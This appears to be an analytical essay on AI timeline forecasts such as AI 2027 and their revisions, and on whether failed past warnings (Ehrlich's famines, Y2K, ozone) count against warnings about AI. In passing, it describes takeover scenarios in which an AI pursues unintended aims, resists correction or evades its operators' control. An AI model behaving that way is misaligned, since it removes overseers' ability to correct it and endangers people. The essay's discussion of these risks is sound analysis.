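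Before the August post, some members of the group had allowed for government action or other deliberate slowdowns in their dates, and others had not. From that post on, all the dates assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. They are therefore conditional projections, like the standard run of World3, and a date that passes without the event will count against the forecasters only if nobody has slowed AI down.

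In the latest and sharpest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that METR estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. They calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's entire human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of this happening before 2029.

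One estimate therefore moved the forecast by more than a year, and METR's range for it was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the lower end, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold. The group published in a hurry because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Lifland's median has moved from 2030 to 2032, back to 2030 and then to 2027, so any single median is a poor basis for a plan. Still, this is a better record of revision than most older futurists left. The forecasters published reasons for every change, and their dates moved in both directions, whereas I. J. Good's date for superhuman machines moved steadily later.

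### The forecasters grade themselves

The group also checks the story against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the story's pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The score depends on how they combine the results. Averages across categories gave 58 to 66 per cent, while individual predictions gave a mean of 75 and a median of 84. With more data, they raised the main figure to about 75 per cent in July, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90.

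The August grading lists some clear misses. In the story, China had merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and the leading American company had secured itself against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. Neither had happened in reality. The largest error was about how much the public cares about AI, which had not changed in the survey the forecasters chose. They now wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure. The estimate that China was about six months behind held up well.

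Self-grading has obvious dangers, but these predictions were specific enough for others to repeat the grading. Muehlhauser found that apparently nobody connected with the famous old studies had done anything similar. The grading provides little evidence about the most dramatic part of the story, because that was set in 2027.

### How readers took a story with a year in its title

The group counted almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks. The story's introduction called it a best guess and compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go. Despite this caution, the story had a date as its title, and five research supplements supported it.

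Readers interpreted the story differently. *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025), a report from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human, treats it as a plausible warning and stresses that it is not presented as inevitable. The university used it as a scenario in Kahn's sense, to test whether current ideas of responsible innovation could cope with the fast pace it describes. Axios' *First look* (2026), written for a general audience, summarized it as a report "predicting dire outcomes from AI development". *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* praises the forecasters for being open about the limits of their approach and blames a large group of readers for ignoring what the forecasters wrote.

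The work was written as a story, which made that mistake easy. A story has to choose one path, and every added detail makes it more vivid but less probable. If a plot contains ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole plot has a 35 per cent chance. The supplements gave ranges spanning decades, but most people read the story instead. titotal objected most strongly to the way a rough model made the fiction seem rigorous. The graphs in *The Limits to Growth* had the same problem, although they left off the dates.

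### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The models' early dates depend heavily on the assumption that AI will accelerate its own development. When titotal removed the research speed-up from Lifland's preferred version of the 2025 model, the median arrival date moved four years later. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and want experiments to improve it.

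Making one part of research much faster can speed up the whole only slightly. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time in a project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 64 per cent of its former time (60 for the other work and 4 for coding), so it goes 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run.

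Whether AI can also do the rest of the work is harder to test. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, many evaluations over the past year found that agents could make progress on AI research tasks where success is easy to check, but such tasks are narrow. In the article's two case studies, agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

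Two case studies are limited evidence, and they tested whether AI can replace a researcher, which is harder than helping one. The August update also mentions contrary early results from P-Zero Research, in which an Anthropic model matched human experts at judging which experiments were worth running, though only on tasks with checkable answers. AI was clearly speeding up engineering by late 2026, but nobody had shown that it could supply the original ideas the fastest forecasts depend on.

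Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US database of occupations, divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI has automated each on a scale from 0 to 5. If Epoch AI repeated the ratings every few months, forecasters could track the feedback loop itself over time and rely less on staff surveys.

### A delay of two or three days

Governments and companies have begun to use these models to judge policies. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project modelled the effect, and its median estimate was that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s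 “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The model's estimate of the delay's effect is more reliable than a date from the same model. The estimate is the difference between a run with the delay and one without, so an error that shifts both runs equally cancels out. The low estimate also has a plausible cause, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the six weeks.

Errors in the feedback loop do not cancel, however, because the loop determines how much a delay matters. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's latest model to study another of Amodei's proposals, that companies wait before using a new model for their own AI research. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days, more than ten times the effect of the six-week delay. The larger effect makes sense because the wait applies to every new model and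 the training delay happened once, but it also shows that a delay's effect depends heavily on where in the loop it falls. The two estimates also have different endpoints, since superintelligence comes later than the first dangerous capabilities.

The model's record does not show enough precision for a regulator to know whether the training delay postponed advanced AI by two days or twenty. The coding error in the 2025 version moved its median by nine months, about a hundred times the delay's estimated effect. Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so a finding that Anthropic's step achieves little suits the group's policy. The model can reasonably support the claims that one company's six-week delay postpones advanced AI by far less than six weeks, and that repeated delays postpone it by more than a single one.

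## Do failed warnings of the past count against warnings about AI?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive leave open whether it will do great harm. People who doubt that it will often point out that experts have warned of catastrophe many times and been wrong. Their favourite example is the famines Ehrlich predicted. How much this record counts against warnings about AI depends on which past warnings they include, and on what the record would look like if some of the dangers had been real.

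### The analogy in its holders' words

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) opens with a quotation from Ehrlich, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." A reader could mistake it for the words of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who had just written in *Time* that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The article criticises both men for thinking disaster is nearly unavoidable and for having too much reputation at stake to change their minds. It asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit that he was wrong, and predicts that he never will. It also argues that believing such people does harm. It blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and argues that a pause in AI research would kill patients whom new drugs could have saved.

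In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says that every earlier one proved mistaken. His list includes overpopulation, peak oil and a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine. He makes one exception, for nuclear war. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Pinker (2026) applies similar doubts to *AI 2027*. An earlier essay of his set newer fears about robots and nanobots beside older ones about overpopulation, pollution and resource shortages.

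Ben Landau-Taylor gives the most careful version in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He finds that the fear of technology destroying civilisation became popular only after the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. He argues that each scare since the war has followed much the same course. Intellectuals describe something that would be fatal if taken to its extreme. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, on looser assumptions. Journalists and novelists drop the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years most people lose interest.

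Landau-Taylor's history explains why such stories spread whether or not they are true. A warning's popularity is therefore poor evidence of danger and no evidence of safety. He accepts this, and says that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

### Alexander's reply

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answered an argument that people once feared coffee, coffee proved safe, and so AI will prove safe too. He wrote that other warnings came true, and that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol until both had done enormous harm. Anyone who argues from false alarms therefore has to show that they are more common than ignored dangers.

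Alexander also asks how the example was chosen. If a historian picked past warnings at random and the first one had failed, that would be slight evidence that warnings tend to fail. If an advocate searched until a failure turned up, it would show only that at least one warning had failed, which everybody already knew. Alexander admits that his own side also picks examples that suit its case. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one, but that story does not show that superintelligence is possible.

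The blogger algon33 went further in October 2025, arguing that the alarmists in the usual examples were mostly right about the effects but wrong about the balance of good and harm. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did lead to revolutions, but looms and books did more good than harm. This is a fair correction to lists of silly fears, but it helps warnings about AI less than it first appears, because a prediction of extinction is a claim about the balance of good and harm, which the old alarmists judged least reliably.

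### What a warning is worth

Past false alarms bear on AI through their effect on how seriously to take a new warning. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how. Let D mean that a technology is dangerous and W that people warn about it:

P(D given W) = P(W given D) × P(D) / [P(W given D) × P(D) + P(W given not D) × P(not D)]

Suppose that 1 per cent of new technologies are dangerous, and that people warn about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 30 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 10 are dangerous, and people warn about 9 of them. People also warn about 297 of the 990 safe ones. That makes 306 warnings, of which 9 are correct, so the probability that a technology is dangerous, given a warning, is 9/306, or about 3 per cent.

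With these invented numbers, 97 of every 100 warnings are false alarms, yet a warning still triples the probability that a technology is dangerous. So warnings can be useful evidence despite a long list of failures. They would be useless only if people were as likely to warn about a safe technology as a dangerous one. To show that, a sceptic would have to count the safe technologies that nobody warned about, such as stainless steel, and nobody keeps a list of those.

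A warning with a 3 per cent chance of coming true is probably wrong, but it may still justify precautions, as it would for an airline told that a plane had a 3 per cent chance of crashing. Precautions can also do terrible harm, as the sterilisations in India did, so a small probability cannot justify every measure proposed out of fear.

### Which past cases to count

The inputs depend on the reference class, the set of past cases that someone chooses as a guide. The figures below are invented to show how much the answer changes with that choice.

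| How someone classes AI | Dangerous before any warning | Warnings if dangerous | Warnings if safe | Danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more new technology | 1% | 90% | 30% | 2.9% |
| The same, in a society that panics about everything | 1% | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| A technology whose own developers warn about it | 1% | 90% | 3% | 23% |
| A technology meant to outdo people at most tasks | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
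| A threat of human extinction | 0.01% | 90% | 30% | 0.03% |

AI belongs to all of these classes, so there is no way to choose between them by arithmetic. A broad class contains many cases, but most of them are not much like AI. Narrowing the class makes the cases more like AI but leaves so few that the percentages are guesses.

People also disagree about how to score the same case. Lewis treats nuclear war as the one real threat to human existence, while Landau-Taylor includes it among exaggerated fears. Landau-Taylor lists global warming as a failed apocalypse, but Alexander lists it as a danger people ignored for too long. Lewis says a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people failed, because Covid-19 killed 7 million. But a pandemic did begin within months, and the World Health Organization estimates that it killed about 15 million people in the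 first two years, including deaths not recorded as Covid. The British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. He was wrong, but the war killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, so his fear was justified.

Sceptics have also made wrong predictions about AI. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) lists doubts about AI progress that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 debate was about whether larger models would stop failing at sums such as adding one trophy to two, and the next model did this easily. These misses are embarrassing, but Alexander chose them to win an argument, so his own objection to selected examples applies. They also concern how capable AI would become, and a person can be wrong about that and still be right that AI will be safe.

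### Why survivors have a biased record

If a warning of extinction comes true, no one survives to record it. Suppose a civilisation faces ten threats, each with a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. About 35 out of 100 such civilisations would survive all ten (0.9^10), and historians in each would look back on ten failed warnings. If each threat had only a 0.1 per cent chance, about 99 would survive, with the same record. Survivors therefore cannot tell from the record alone whether each threat had a 10 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying them.

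Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Some argue that survival is still evidence of low risk, because it is more likely when the risk is low. In this example it would favour the safer world by 99 to 35, a factor of a little under three, which gives the sceptic only modest help. Others argue that survival is no evidence about the risk, because people could not have observed anything else.

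Neither view excuses Ehrlich's failed prediction. As Alexander observes, warnings about overpopulation never claimed that everyone would die. If hundreds of millions had starved in the 1970s, billions of others would have been alive to record it, so the absence of those famines is ordinary evidence that Ehrlich was wrong. People would also survive to notice AI disasters that fall short of extinction. A long period without any would be good evidence of safety, but capable AI agents have existed for only a few years.

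### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the gases, and industry found substitutes. Landau-Taylor rightly cites those substitutes as proof that industry could solve its pollution problems, but manufacturers replaced the gases because scientists had raised the alarm and governments had set limits.

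The year 2000 computer bug is a more mixed case. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years on repairs, and little went wrong when the date changed. Engineers could demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, so the danger to unrepaired systems was real. But countries that spent far less, such as Italy, also had few failures. They may have relied less on old software or received repaired programs from foreign suppliers. Even so, their experience suggests that predictions of general collapse were exaggerated.

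Some of Ehrlich's defenders make the same claim for him. Discover's *The Upside to Alarmism?* suggests that his predictions could have come true if he had not frightened a generation of policymakers into action, and notes that funding for population programmes rose greatly. Ehrlich himself told OpenMind that slower population growth, better technology and perhaps the alarm itself had helped avert famine.

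India's wheat harvest was already rising when Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* warned in 1968 of mass famine in the 1970s. New varieties that the agronomist Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico reached India in large quantities in 1966, and the harvest grew from about 11 million tonnes in 1967 to more than 16 million in 1968. The historian Derek Hoff notes in The Conversation that technological optimists were already pointing to the higher yields, and the Genetic Literacy Project (2026) concludes that the warning was out of date when Ehrlich made it. Econlib (2014) cites the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, who lists six famines that each killed more than a million people in the fifty years before the book. The worst he lists since then, in North Korea, killed between 600,000 and a million.

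Population programmes could not have slowed growth enough in time to prevent the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s. If the world's population had kept growing at its 1968 rate of 2.09 per cent, it would have reached about 4.5 billion in 1980 instead of about 4.4 billion. The slowdown meant some 2 per cent fewer people, and all of those missing would have been children under twelve. In India, where the sterilisation drive was harshest, the population still grew from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* points out that the country never ran out of food. Slower growth did matter for later decades.

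| Warning | Did the remedy follow the warning? | Evidence apart from the warning | Does the defence work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Yes, from 1987 | Measured losses over Antarctica | Yes |
| Year 2000 bug | Yes, mostly in the late 1990s | Tests on unrepaired computers | For the fault, but less for general collapse |
| Famine in the 1970s | No, the new seeds came first | Harvests were already rising | No |

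A warner can fairly claim to have prevented a disaster when people applied a remedy after the warning and independent evidence shows what would have happened otherwise. Without such evidence the warning becomes unfalsifiable, because the warner can claim to have been right if the disaster happens and to have prevented it if it does not.

Companies and governments have begun to act on warnings about AI, so if no disaster has happened by 2035, it could easily be unclear whether the warnings were wrong or the precautions worked. Some people will credit the precautions. That would be hard to believe of Anthropic's six-week training delay, which had an estimated effect of two or three days. It would be much easier to believe if testers had caught a system evading its operators' control and the system had stopped after developers changed its training.

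The political scientist Mueller (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* that giving a probability is another way to escape refutation. If AI has not wiped out humanity within a decade, people who gave that outcome a 10 per cent chance will be able to say they were "90 percent right". He contrasts them with the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that nothing could prevent a third world war and lost credibility as the years passed.

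Mueller is right that a quiet decade would hardly count against a 10 per cent forecast. If a sceptic puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, a quiet decade has a probability of 99.9 per cent on the sceptic's view and 90 per cent on the forecaster's, which favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. But a 10 per cent forecast is still a legitimate statement of belief, and Morgenthau's forecast was testable mainly because he was unreasonably certain. People who warn about AI can make their views easier to check by also forecasting developments that should come earlier, such as how often AI agents will disobey instructions.

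### How AI differs from overpopulation

| | Ehrlich's famines | Catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who warns | A biologist from outside farm science, among others | Leading AI researchers, company staff and outsiders |
| Whether developers agree | Partly | Many do, and keep building |
| When people can check | Within about ten years | Abilities every few months, catastrophe perhaps not until 2100 |
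| Mechanism | Familiar and measured every year | Without precedent |

Some of the people who warn about AI helped build it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies current systems, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The contrast with Ehrlich's case is imperfect, because Borlaug, who helped develop the new crops, also warned in his 1970 Nobel lecture that they had won only a breathing space and that population growth must slow.

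Developers' agreement carries the most weight when it goes against their own interests. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful may also be advertising it, so a warning from a former employee is easier to trust in that respect. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, said on American television that humanity might not exist in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) credits Coxon with revealing what people at those companies think, but considers some of the claims speculative and outside Coxon's expertise.

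*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, and in its darker ending the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Pinker observed in late November that 2027 was about six weeks away. If the year passes without advanced AI, that will count against the forecast of arrival but leave the forecast of extinction almost untested. Alexander, a co-author, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date.

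The analogy between famine and AI depends mostly on whether people have time to respond. Food shortages develop over seasons, and as prices rise, farmers and governments respond. Ehrlich underestimated that response. In the AI scenarios, a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and becomes able to stop people from correcting it. If such failures begin small and grow slowly, engineers can respond as farmers did, and the failure of Ehrlich's forecast is a reason for optimism. If the first serious failure cannot be corrected, nobody gets a chance to adapt. The history of famine cannot show which is more likely.

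### What 81 academic papers assume

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three researchers linked to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examined how well scholars argue for such scenarios. In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 entries. They removed 45 duplicates, discarded others after reading the abstracts, and ended with 81 papers. At least two of the three read each paper to determine how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and which material and political conditions it took into account.

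Many papers defined AI by comparison with people, and many invoked consciousness, sentience or autonomy without showing how a machine would acquire them. Few clearly defined "artificial general intelligence". Probability estimates were common and varied widely. One author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while two others suggest that building AI from language models could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Some papers predicted a sudden leap to superintelligence but gave no clear signs to watch for. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that AI depends on.

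The reviewers turned these findings into a checklist of questions, such as whether an argument relies on test scores from closed games, whether it shifts from present AI to a vaguer future kind, and whether the people making it gain from the attention.

The complaint about false precision is sound, and it affects the calculation above. Several of the papers cite the same expert survey on human-level AI, so the 81 papers count as far fewer than 81 independent warnings. The complaint about missing material conditions does not apply to the whole debate. Cotra's model and GATE consist largely of assumptions about chips and spending. Neither was in the sample, which left out the reports and blogs where much of this work appears. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases do not cover every view in the field.

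Their conclusion also goes further than their method allows. They call the scenarios speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. A study of how papers argue can show that scholars have given poor reasons for expecting a catastrophe, but not whether one will come. The economists' attack on *The Limits to Growth* had the same limitation. The danger also does not require a conscious machine, because a system could resist correction without feeling anything.

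### Crying wolf

Marcus does not think that AI is harmless. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, written in early 2026, he complains that people who announced that human-level AI was imminent sped up what they wanted to slow down. He says that by insisting language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies free publicity and persuaded governments that the technology was vital. He thinks this helps explain why Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

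Landau-Taylor makes the related point that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to create their AI companies. If so, the warning was partly self-fulfilling, unlike the ozone warnings, which helped prevent the harm they predicted. Nobody can measure how large this effect was, and the commercial success of ChatGPT would have attracted a great deal of money even without Yudkowsky's predictions.

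Marcus also fears that the public will ignore a justified alarm when truly general AI arrives. Discover quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who similarly argued in 2009 that Ehrlich had numbed many people to real environmental threats by crying wolf so often. The evidence for such numbing is mostly anecdotal. Lewis and Pessimists Archive use Ehrlich to dismiss warnings about AI, but they might have dismissed those warnings anyway.

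Marcus's premise that short timelines were badly wrong is weaker now than when he first stated it. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that timelines of two or three years "don't even pass the sniff test", partly because language models struggled with reasoning. Alexander points out that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That removes one of Marcus's main reasons for rejecting the shortest timelines, though it does not make them right.

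In the fable, the boy's false alarms gave the villagers a reason to distrust him but no information about wolves. The main harm from a failed AI warning would likewise be that people take the next one less seriously, and timing could make that harm large. If Landau-Taylor is right that the public loses interest in a predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years, the interest in an AI apocalypse that ChatGPT set off in 2022 would fade between about 2042 and 2052. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI able to outperform professionals in 2050, within that period, assuming it comes this century.
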